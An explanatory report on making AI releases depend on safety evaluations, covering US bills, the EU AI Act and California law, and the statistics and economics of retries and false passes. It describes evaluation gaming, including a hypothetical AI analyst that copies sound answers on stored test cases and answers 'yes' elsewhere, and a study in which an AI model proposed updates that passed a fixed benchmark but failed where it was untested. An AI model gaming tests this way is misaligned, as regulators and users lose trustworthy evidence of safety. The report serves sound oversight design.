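# Incentive effects of making AI deployment depend on passing safety evaluations

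## Where does the release of an AI system depend on passing an evaluation?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can or will do, used to judge the risk of releasing it. Testers might ask a language model for help with a weapon, or have it attack a simulated computer network to see how far it breaks in. Developers have run such tests on their own models for years. The newer idea is a deployment gate, a rule that a system cannot go on sale, or its maker cannot get a licence, until the system has passed. The evaluator, the body that runs or judges the test, can be a government agency, a private firm or a team inside the developer.

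The argument for requiring an AI system to pass a safety evaluation before release is that the developer earns the revenue while other people bear much of the harm if the system goes wrong, so the developer will tend to accept more risk than those people would. But this requirement rewards passing the evaluation, which is not quite the same as being safe. An evaluation can pass an unsafe system (a false pass) or fail a safe one (a false fail). A stricter pass mark reduces false passes but increases false fails, which are also harmful because useful systems then reach their users late or never.

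Unlike most crash-tested cars, AI systems keep changing after release. Developers train them further, add tools, loosen filters and let customers adapt them. An evaluation passed in March may therefore mean little by June. A rule that makes release depend on an evaluation also needs to specify what kind or size of change requires the developer to have the system evaluated again.

### How a developer can respond to a gate

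Orrin, a hypothetical company, wants to sell a chemistry assistant. Before release, the assistant must pass a test of 200 questions about toxic agents, and it fails if it gives more than four dangerous answers. It gives eleven, so Orrin can't release it.

Orrin can repair the system by removing the danger the evaluation is meant to detect. Its engineers find the material on toxin synthesis in the training data, take it out and retrain. The new version gives two dangerous answers, and a chemist who spends a week asking it her own questions gets nothing useful. People who set a gate hope for this kind of repair, but it takes Orrin three months.

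Resubmission is quicker. After the failure, Orrin enters the system or a variant of it again. The model words its answers slightly differently on each run, so the count varies, and the company has a dozen saved versions from different points in training. If nothing limits the attempts, Orrin can keep entering them until one scores four by luck. Resubmission also has legitimate uses. A company that has repaired its system has to resubmit it, and if a careless grader had marked harmless textbook chemistry as dangerous, a second try would correct the false fail.

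Gaming is a change that raises the chance of passing without a matching fall in danger. Suppose Orrin trains the model to refuse questions phrased the way the evaluator phrases them. The model then passes with no dangerous answers, but it still answers when a user presents the same question as a page from a laboratory notebook. In practice, gaming can be hard to distinguish from repair. Training a model to refuse more often probably lowers the danger a bit, so the distinction depends on whether the danger fell by as much as the score did.

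Finally, Orrin might avoid the full evaluation. Suppose the gate covers only systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Orrin could release a general model just under that threshold and sell the chemistry training as a separate add-on, which customers could combine with the model in an afternoon. Or it could call the launch a research preview. Both are examples of fragmentation, which means dividing, staging or relabelling a system or a company so that no part meets the conditions for a full evaluation.

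### What a failure costs

Which of these Orrin picks will depend a good deal on what happens to it if it fails, and the rules people describe as AI safety gates differ greatly on this. Under the strictest rules, a developer that fails cannot legally release the system. Under a weaker rule, the developer can still release it but loses some protection in court if the system later hurts someone. Under a still weaker one, failure leads to an adverse audit report that regulators, customers and journalists can read. A developer can also set the gate itself in a published safety policy, so that releasing after a failure breaks the company's own commitment.

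As of December 2026, the soft kinds exist in American law, some of them only just, but the hard kind exists there only in proposals. China's filing system, which requires public chatbots to clear a regulator before launch, is the main legal bar to release already in operation.

### A legal bar on release

The US federal government has deliberately avoided making release depend on passing an evaluation. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process that developers may use to measure how good their models are at hacking. A sufficiently capable model becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government early access to it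 under a voluntary framework. The order states that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury designs the benchmark and sets the threshold, working with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The firm also warns that the government may be able to widen or narrow its review without public notice. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the voluntary framework.

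Sources differ on when the government gets early access to a model. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that access begins up to 30 days before the model's broader release. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, who get it early to help protect critical infrastructure. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, gives the same account as BGR, and their version is more specific. If BGR and MeriTalk are right, the 30 days give the government a head start over other early users, which is weaker than a waiting period before the public launch. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

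So there is no pass mark that a developer must reach and no penalty for a bad score, which means that passing is not formally a condition of release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a series of federal steps since April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, together amount to de facto licensing, though it concedes that no single step does. This is an advocate's interpretation, but it matters for incentives because a developer that expects trouble after a bad result will treat passing even a voluntary test as a condition of release.

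A bill in the US Congress, the American AI Security Act, would tie the release of some AI models to an NSA evaluation. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced it with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a developer would give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would then have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Release would generally depend on the developer implementing the NSA's recommendations. A substantial modification would restart the process. The bill is with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

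A failure under this bill would produce a list of things to fix. That seems better for encouraging repairs than a bare score, because the developer has no number to beat by rerunning the test. But someone still has to decide whether the developer has done what the NSA recommended, and the reliability of that decision depends heavily on whether they retest the model or read a letter from the company.

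The bill also allows the developer to release the model if the government does not finish its review in time. This protects companies from agency delays, but a dangerous model could be released because the reviewers ran out of time. How often that happened would depend on staffing. Gottheimer argues for government testing on the grounds that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it, and he seems to assume that the NSA has enough of both.

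In a similar, earlier Senate bill, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 an evaluation programme inside the Department of Energy, with steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Any developer whose systems cross a threshold of computing power would have to take part, and could deploy them only if it complied. Developers required to take part in a test may not have to pass it, and they would respond quite differently if they did.

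Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act goes furthest. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a legislative framework, which she released on 1 October but has not introduced as a bill. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their right to operate, smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. High-risk systems would also have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities and receive federal approval before release. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is hard to tell who would need a charter.

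Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. This model implies that developers could not release a system until it passed an evaluation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, which might or might not allow developers to release systems that fail its tests.

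In the EU, developers can release a general-purpose AI model without the European Commission's approval, but the Commission can act against the model afterwards. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2026. Under Articles 92 and 93, it can evaluate a model itself, ask the provider to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict the model's access to the market or have it withdrawn or recalled. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Developers therefore have to worry less about the first test than about what the Commission might find later, when the product has customers and a recall is expensive.

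### Protection in court

California came close to tying legal protection for AI developers to certification of their models. An early version of its SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have claimed a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning the court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the wording of that draft. An uncertified model would have remained legal to sell, but its developer would have faced lawsuits without this presumption, which could be worth a great deal of money to a large company.

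The legislature dropped the presumption and passed a much weaker bill. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official text from the state record as Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, which the governor approved on 9 September. Accounts of the bill disagree on whether it became law, partly because summaries of abandoned drafts still circulate. GovBuddy's own summary above the official text still describes a new safety commission that is not in the enacted version. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, confirms the signature, says the law takes effect on 1 January, and calls the framework voluntary.

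Under the enacted text, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate independent verification organisations, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one to release a system. In a lawsuit over harm, having had an audit under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is an odd way to encourage safety, because the benefit comes from having had an audit, and it is left to the court to ask about the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification organisations.

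### An adverse audit report

The most detailed proposal in Washington is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which people often describe as a licensing bill, though it is not one. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees that day as the last action. OpenAI endorsed the bill's independent audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

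The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. The duties it imposes grow with the size of the company. A "large" developer has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. The figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Affiliates' revenues and spending count towards the totals, which makes it harder for a company to avoid a tier by spinning off a subsidiary.

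Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, where a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

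The verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, and list the corrective actions it thinks necessary. The company would have 14 days to explain in writing what it will do about them, and the verifier would have seven more to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The company would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Fines would run up to $1 million per violation per day, but they would apply to violations such as refusing access, withholding reports or misleading the government. The bill leaves it to later regulations to specify when a company must carry out a recommended correction.

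None of this stops a release. A developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model before or when it deploys the model, including the results of its risk assessments. The results do not have to be favourable, and the developer does not have to wait for the verifier. A company that values its reputation might repair a model to avoid a bad report, but a company in a hurry might decide that it can tolerate a bad report in six months.

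As a backstop, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on that ground. If the Center for American Progress is right about informal licensing, this clause would presumably end some of it.

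The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It defines auditing to include any requirement to obtain certification or approval as a condition of release, so a state could no longer set up a hard gate against catastrophic risk, even if Congress had not set one up either. According to Trahan's summary, the clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Of the three, only the Illinois law already requires outside audits.

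### A breach of the company's own policy

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

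A company that promises not to release a model that fails its own test makes release depend on an evaluation. SB 53 makes such promises partly enforceable, because a developer that does not comply with its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The weakness is that the developer writes the framework, so a company that expects to fail can choose vaguer thresholds at the outset or rewrite them later. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and by requiring a large developer that significantly changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. Having to justify a weaker framework in public would discourage such changes, though probably not by much if competitors are weakening theirs too.

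### The regimes compared

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Who tests | What triggers a retest | What follows a failure | Does it address resubmission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June (in force, voluntary) | Federal agencies, with developers who choose to take part | No mandatory trigger | No penalty or bar on release | No |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA | Deployment after a substantial modification | Release generally waits until the developer implements the NSA's recommendations | No known rule |
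| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed private verifier, for the largest developers | At least every six months; the Commerce Department can order extra assessments, for example after a substantial modification | Published report with corrective actions; suspension only for imminent catastrophic risk | Only for requests to lift a suspension |
| National AI Charter Act (framework, no bill) | Government facilities | Company charters expire after ten years; no known trigger for changed systems | No approval, so no release | No known rule |
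| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission, after the provider's own tests | No fixed trigger; the Commission can open an evaluation | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | No |
| California SB 813 (law, effective 1 January 2027) | Designated verifier, if the developer hires one | None | Release stays legal; a court may weigh the audit | No |
| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer, under its own framework | A new or substantially modified model needs a new public report | Penalty for breaching the framework | No |

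Much of the third column depends on the phrase "substantial modification". The FRONTIER Act defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights (the numbers that training produces) or adding a feature, that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The definition is slightly circular, because it is also used to decide when a new assessment is necessary. Since it concerns how the model is deployed, it may not cover an unannounced round of further training. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write proper criteria.

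The last column is nearly empty because the only explicit rule on trying again comes from the FRONTIER Act's suspension orders. A developer under an order can apply to have it lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. After a refusal, the Secretary may summarily reject another application unless it rests in substantial part on new facts. The government likewise cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers versions of the model that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, as well as later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs.

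For ordinary assessments, the closest thing to a record of attempts is the public report that accompanies a release. The report must include each assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out on the model under its framework, with the results. On a natural reading, a company that ran the same assessment six times on the same model would have to list all six runs. The report would not include saved versions that the company tried but never released.

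## What does a pass show when a developer may try again?

Even a dangerous system will sometimes pass an evaluation by luck, so a pass means less if the developer could have tried many times to get it. How much less depends on the number of attempts and on what the developer did between them.

### The chance of passing at least once

Suppose an unsafe system has a probability p of passing a single attempt. It then fails that attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, the system fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it passes at least once is therefore

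1 − (1 − p)^k

If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing on each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once is 23% with five attempts and 64% with twenty.

Rudner (2001) points out in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees* that any test that is not perfectly reliable will misclassify some of the people who take it. The probability p that an unsafe system passes a single attempt can be well above 5%. If p were 16%, an unsafe system would have a 58% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

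The value of p also depends on where the burden of proof lies. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules for releasing an updated AI model. The first releases the update unless the test shows with statistical confidence that it is too harmful. The second releases it only if the test shows with statistical confidence that it is acceptable. In a simulation of an update that was slightly worse than the rules allowed on one of 32 tasks, the first rule released it 99.7% of the time and the second 2.6%. A small, noisy test rarely gives a conclusive result, and the first rule treats an inconclusive result as a pass.

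Retries also help safe systems that failed by chance. Suppose 1,000 systems apply for release and 700 are safe. A safe system passes an attempt 90% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. Every developer whose system fails resubmits it unchanged, up to a total of five attempts.

| Attempt | Safe systems that pass on it | Unsafe systems that pass on it | Unsafe share of passes on this attempt | Unsafe share of all passes so far |
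|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 15 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 63 | 14 | 18% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 68% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 13 | 95% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | over 99% | 8.8% |

A second attempt passes 63 of the 70 safe systems that failed the first, along with 14 unsafe ones. That would be a reasonable tradeoff for many products, though probably not for a system that could help someone make a weapon. From the third attempt on, more unsafe systems than safe ones pass, because almost all the safe ones have already passed.

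A customer who knows only that a system passed should put the chance that it is unsafe at 8.8%. Learning that it passed on the fifth attempt should make the customer nearly certain that it is unsafe. The number of attempts is therefore worth knowing, even under a rule that doesn't limit it.

A published pass rate can hide all of this. *A Short Note on the Relationship Between Pass Rate and Multiple Attempts* (Cheng and Liu, 2016) derives formulas for how an exam's pass rate changes when candidates may retake it but don't improve. As more attempts are allowed, the share of people who pass rises, but the share of sittings that end in a pass falls. In the example above, allowing five attempts raises the share of systems that pass from 65% to 77%, while the share of attempts that end in a pass drops to 36%. An agency could use the same results to claim that its gate had become easier or harder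 to pass.

How good retries look also depends on the share of applicants that are unsafe, and the 30% used here is invented. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* analyses three medical-school tests for which unqualified students made up less than 2% of those examined. About a third of the unqualified students passed each test, but 60–65% of the students who failed would have passed an equivalent repeat, largely because most of those who failed were qualified and had been unlucky. A generous retake rule does little damage if nearly all AI systems that reach an evaluation are safe, but a lot if developers submit dangerous systems in the hope of passing by luck. Whether developers would do that depends on how burdensome each attempt is.

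### What the developer changed between attempts

The formula fits best when a developer resubmits the same system. Orrin's chemistry assistant gave eleven dangerous answers to 200 questions, and the limit was four. If its true rate of dangerous answers is 11 in 200 and the evaluator draws new questions each time, a rerun has about a 1.3% chance of producing four or fewer. Orrin would need about fifty reruns for an even chance of passing, and they would not make the assistant any safer.

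Orrin could instead enter each of its dozen saved versions. Some may be safer than others, in which case a version that passes is more likely to be one of the safer ones. But if all twelve are about as dangerous as the original, a version that passes was only lucky, and Orrin's chance of getting at least one through is about 15%, the same as if it had entered the original twelve times.

Repairing a system between attempts can lower the chance that it is unsafe. If, in the example of 1,000 systems, every developer works on its system after the first failure and half of the unsafe ones become safe, the unsafe share among systems that pass on the second attempt is 3.6%, compared with 18% without repairs. A pass on the second attempt can therefore be almost as reassuring as a pass on the first, provided that the developer really repaired the system in between. The evaluator can't tell from the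 scores whether that happened, since it sees a fail followed by a pass either way.

Medical examiners have the same problem with doctors who retake exams, and they have much more data. McManus and Ludka (2012), in *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, asked whether doctors who passed a resit had improved or just been lucky. They used results from the UK exam for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians, which has set no limit on attempts since 1999. They had 70,856 attempts by 39,335 candidates for the first of its three parts alone, and one candidate sat that part 26 times. They fitted a curve to each candidate's marks over successive attempts to separate lasting improvement from chance variation between sittings.

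Candidates did improve, up to at least the tenth attempt on the first part, the fourth on the second part and the sixth on the clinical exam. The gains shrank with each attempt, and candidates seemed to approach a personal ceiling. McManus and Ludka concluded that the results gave little support for a fixed limit on attempts, but they also found unlimited attempts hard to justify because luck matters more as attempts add up.

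But the improvement was in the underlying ability to do well in the exam, which McManus and Ludka warn is separate from how good a doctor is with patients. A developer could likewise get steadily better at an evaluation without making its system much safer, and a curve fitted to its scores would show real improvement at the evaluation.

Health Education England's *Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re sits, timing and frequency* argues that resits are less of a concern after a long period of retraining, because the unfit doctors who pass them are probably few compared with those who passed at the first sitting. In the example of 1,000 systems, this roughly holds if developers make repairs before trying again, since about seven unsafe systems pass on the second attempt, compared with 15 on the first. It does not hold if developers retry without making repairs, since 14 unsafe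 systems then pass on the second attempt.

### When the attempts are not independent

In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because the same system usually fails for the same reasons. If Orrin's evaluator reuses its 200 questions, and the system gives dangerous answers to the same eleven every time, Orrin will fail no matter how often it reruns the test.

Suppose that 90% of unsafe systems never pass a certain test, while the other 10% pass half the time because it often misses their particular danger. An unsafe system picked at random has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt. Five attempts raise this only to 9.7%, and twenty to 10%, well below the 23% and 64% that the formula gives. Retries do less harm in this case, although the systems that get through are the ones the test is worst at catching. Retries also help fewer safe systems pass, because a grader who marks harmless textbook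 chemistry as dangerous will presumably do so again.

The numbers move the other way when a developer learns from its failures. If its chance of passing starts at 5% and doubles with each attempt, as it works out what the evaluator is looking for, it has a 92% chance of having passed by the fifth attempt. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical extreme case, in which an AI system analyses data to decide, for example, whether a product works. The system copies a sound analysis on every stored test case and answers "yes" on all other data. It passes the stored test every time, but it is always wrong on new data where the right answer is "no".

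Evidence from exams is mixed on how much reused questions matter. *When another assessment attempt is bad for progress* argues that when exams are drawn from a question bank, candidates become more likely with each resit to get questions they have seen before. But *Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams* reports that people who failed and then took the same exam again gained no more than people who took a different one of equal difficulty. Reuse may therefore matter little for human candidates, who generally leave without a copy of the questions or the right answers. A developer that keeps the transcripts can train on them, so the result probably doesn't carry over to AI.

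### Dividing the error rate among the candidates

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a developer that searches through many candidate updates for one that passes. Every candidate was slightly too harmful to release, with a true score 2.05 percentage points below the current model's, when the rule allowed a drop of 2 points. Each candidate took a 2,048-item test designed to pass a harmful candidate no more than 5% of the time, and the developer released any that passed.

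With 100 candidates, the developer released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. The formula gives 99.4% when p is 5%. The simulated figure is lower because each candidate was just over the limit and passed about 3.6% of the time, slightly less than the 5% the design allowed.

The standard correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and a 5% limit, each must pass a test that a harmful candidate would pass only 0.05% of the time. The chance that at least one harmful candidate passes can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most 100 × 0.05%, or 5%. This holds even when the candidates resemble one another, as saved versions of one model do. In the simulation, which made the candidates independent, the correction cut harmful releases from 97.5% to 3.0%.

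The test then needs more items, or safe candidates will fail more often. Under the most general of the paper's statistical bounds, a test for 100 candidates needs only about two and a half times as many items as a test for one to keep the same margin of error.

Often there aren't enough test items to evaluate even one candidate. In another of the simulations, a safe update had to pass on eight tasks at once. It passed 0.4% of the time with 128 items per task and practically always with 2,048. Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and it rejected the proposed update in all ten runs. They had 35 to 37 test images per digit and would have needed more than 6,000 just to bring the margin of error down to the tolerance. So a statistically rigorous gate with a small test blocks most releases, which gives developers good reason to lobby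 for less rigorous statistics.

Their paper also describes a way to avoid the correction. The developer can search as widely as it wants using its own data, then choose one candidate and submit only that one to a fresh test. The search doesn't inflate the error rate because it doesn't use the final test. If the candidate fails, the current model stays in use. A repaired version counts as a new attempt and needs new test data, unless the evaluator planned for further attempts in advance.

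Exam designers have a cruder version of the same idea, which is to raise the pass mark for people who retake. Jason Millman's *If at First You Don't Succeed* (1989) is about setting passing scores when candidates may have more than one attempt. McManus and Ludka recommend that examiners work out how much the mark should rise with each attempt, which they call a difficult question.

In principle, a higher pass mark can offset the harm from retries. Suppose the 1,000 systems' scores follow a bell curve and the mark is raised until an unsafe system has a 1% chance of passing each attempt. A safe system's chance then falls from 90% to about 73%. With five attempts, nearly all the safe systems eventually pass, but only about 15 unsafe ones do, the same number as with a single attempt at the old mark. This improves on the single attempt because five tests give more information than one. However,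 it works only if luck on each attempt is independent of the others, and it puts a small developer that can afford only one test at a disadvantage.

### Attempts that nobody else can see

An evaluator can divide the error rate by the number of candidates only if it knows that number. Often only the developer knows it, and the FRONTIER Act's public reports would not change that for unreleased versions.

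Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate the effect of this kind of selection on public leaderboards, which rank AI models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. They measure evidence as the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on one model, vote by vote, at odds that would be fair if that model were no better than its rival. If it really is no better, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching $20 is decent evidence that the model is better.

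If the developer has published the best of V variants, the gambler should have to reach V times as much money. One company privately tested 27 variants before publishing the best, which would raise the bar to $540. At the bet size Khosravi and Huo use for this illustration, a single vote multiplies the winnings by at most 1.1, so reaching the higher bar takes about 35 extra votes, even if all of them favour the model. Ten times as many variants would add only 24 more, since the number of extra votes grows with the logarithm of V. Khosravi and Huo also prove that a much smaller correction would not always be enough.

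Thirty-five votes is very little on a leaderboard with nearly two million, although any one pair of models receives only a small share of the total. The evaluator can make the correction easily, but only if it knows V. The proof also requires a maximum V fixed in advance, and Khosravi and Huo argue from their result that developers should have to register variants before testing them. Whether regulators could enforce such a register is a separate problem.

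### Updates without a fixed end

Dividing by the number of candidates doesn't work when a developer will keep updating a product for years, because nobody knows the final number. Sun and colleagues instead fix a lifetime error budget and give the r-th update a share proportional to 1/r². The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum, π²/6, so the total never exceeds the budget however many updates follow. The first update gets about 61% of the budget for updates, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. Later updates face a stricter test, but by the paper's formula the hundredth needs only a little more than twice as many test cases as the first.

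The evaluator also tests each proposed update on new cases, which it generates only after the developer has frozen the update. The developer may see whether its earlier updates passed and use the results to design the next one. Sun and colleagues prove that the lifetime guarantee still holds, because learning about old test cases gives no advantage on cases that didn't exist yet.

They tried the method, which they call continual validation, on two automated analysts. One decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. The other decides whether an online shop should launch a new feature. For both, the dangerous error was a wrong "yes", and the chance of a "yes" when the right answer was "no" was limited to 5%. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. It was told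 to make the analyst say "yes" more often when that was correct, and to do so safely. The researchers ran this 20 times for each of five deployment rules.

| Rule for deploying an update | Drug analyst: runs that ever deployed a version over the 5% limit | Shop analyst: runs that ever deployed a version over the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 60% |
| Deploy if the analyst finds more true effects | 100% | 95% |
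| Same fixed benchmark every time | 20% | 0% |
| Only versions from a menu approved at the start | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

Testing only for better performance was a poor safeguard. In the shop example, it let through a version that was wrong 82% of the time when the feature didn't work, because an analyst that nearly always answers "yes" will also find nearly every feature that does work.

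The fixed benchmark did well on the shop analyst, where all the harmful updates went wrong in situations it happened to include, and badly on the drug analyst, where they went wrong in situations it left out. In a further experiment, the researchers randomised the test scenarios, and the method rejected four updates that would have changed nothing at the original sample sizes but raised the error rate at others. Nobody had told the developer to cheat, but it was optimising against a test that didn't cover every situation, and some of its proposals went wrong in the situations the test missed.

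The pre-approved menu was safe but rigid. It achieved 52% of an ideal rule's power (the chance of a correct "yes") in the drug example and 80% in the shop example. Continual validation achieved 82% and 96% because it could accept new ideas. In one shop run, the developer proposed checking the data every day, which would have raised the error rate to 17%. After the rejection, the developer proposed a version that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and kept the error rate within the limit. Being allowed to resubmit let the developer make the kind of correction that gate designers hope for.

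The guarantee covers only the kinds of situation the evaluator simulates, and it assumes that a version can't distinguish simulated cases from real ones. Both conditions are easier to meet for drug trials than for AI safety. The researchers could generate as many trials with known right answers as they liked, whereas new questions about toxic agents require one expert to write them and another to grade the replies. An evaluator with a few hundred such questions would run out after a handful of updates.

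A long series of updates can also drift past the limit even if each update correctly passes. If each release may be 2 percentage points worse than the one before, ten releases can add up to a 20-point drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference or keeping a running total of the losses.

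## When does it pay to submit an unsafe system?

The examples so far took the number of unsafe applicants as given. In practice, a developer decides whether to submit its system, and it usually knows more about that system than the regulator does. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (here the regulator) sets the terms and the agent (here the developer) responds using information the principal lacks. If the regulator chooses the terms well, developers won't submit unsafe systems, so the regulator won't have to detect them.

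### The condition for applying

Let p be the chance that a system passes, R the value of approval to the developer and c the cost of an attempt. The developer pays c whatever happens and gains R with probability p, so an attempt is worth pR − c on average. A developer that cares only about average profit therefore applies when

pR > c

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that knows its drug doesn't work. A clinical trial costs $10 million, a useless drug passes 5% of the time, and approval is worth $1 billion. The trial brings in $50 million on average, so the company expects to make $40 million after paying for it. If approval were worth only $100 million, the company would expect to lose $5 million and wouldn't run the trial.

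The same test can therefore make submitting a bad product unprofitable in a small market but profitable in a large one. In the large market, if there were 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and effective drugs passed 80% of the time, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. To deter a company that knows its product is bad, p must be below c/R, which is 1% when approval is worth $1 billion.

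### What retries are worth

Suppose an AI developer faces the same numbers with a system it knows is unsafe, and can submit it as often as it likes. If the attempts are independent, it needs 20 attempts on average to pass, which cost $200 million. Passing earns it $1 billion, so unlimited attempts are worth $800 million. In general they are worth R − c/p, which equals (pR − c)/p, or the value of a single attempt divided by p. Unlimited retries therefore make a profitable application 20 times as profitable in this example, but they can't turn a losing application into a profitable one.

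A penalty F for each failure changes the value of one attempt to pR − c − (1 − p)F. This is zero when F = (pR − c)/(1 − p) = $40 million/0.95, or about $42 million. A slightly larger penalty deters the first attempt and also every later one, because a developer that has just failed faces the same odds, costs and prize as before.

This relies on each attempt costing the full $10 million. In Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus's *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, a regulator needs no correction for multiple tests if research costs rise in proportion to the number of tests. If all the costs are fixed, something like the Bonferroni correction is appropriate. An AI developer that has paid to set up an evaluation can often rerun it for very little. If $10 million bought 20 independent attempts, each would need a false-pass rate of about 0.05% to keep the chance of at least one false pass below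 1%.

It also relies on p staying the same across attempts. In the earlier example, 90% of unsafe systems never pass and the rest pass half the time. The first attempt has a 5% chance of passing, but each failure makes it more likely that the system is one that never passes. A developer that doesn't know which kind it has should give up after three failures, and the right to retry raises the value of applying from $40 million to only $59 million.

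Submitting an unsafe system pays more if the developer learns from each failure. Suppose its chance of passing starts at 0.5% and doubles with each attempt until it is certain to pass. A single attempt loses $5 million on average, but continuing until it passes gains over $900 million. A $42 million penalty for each failure reduces that gain to about $670 million. A penalty that deters developers who don't learn from their failures may therefore do little to deter those who do.

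The value of retries also affects whether a developer repairs a system that fails. Suppose a repair would raise the system's chance of passing to 90%.

| Rule after the first failure | Value of resubmitting unchanged | Value of submitting a repaired system, before the cost of repair | Most that the repair can cost and still be the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more attempt | $40 million | $890 million | $850 million |
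| Unlimited attempts | $800 million | $989 million | $189 million |
| Unlimited attempts, $42 million penalty per failure | About zero | $984 million | $984 million |

With unlimited attempts, a $200 million repair isn't worth making, even though it would almost certainly work. The penalty for failing makes repair much more attractive, and costs the developer little after a repair because the repaired system rarely fails.

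### How strict the test needs to be

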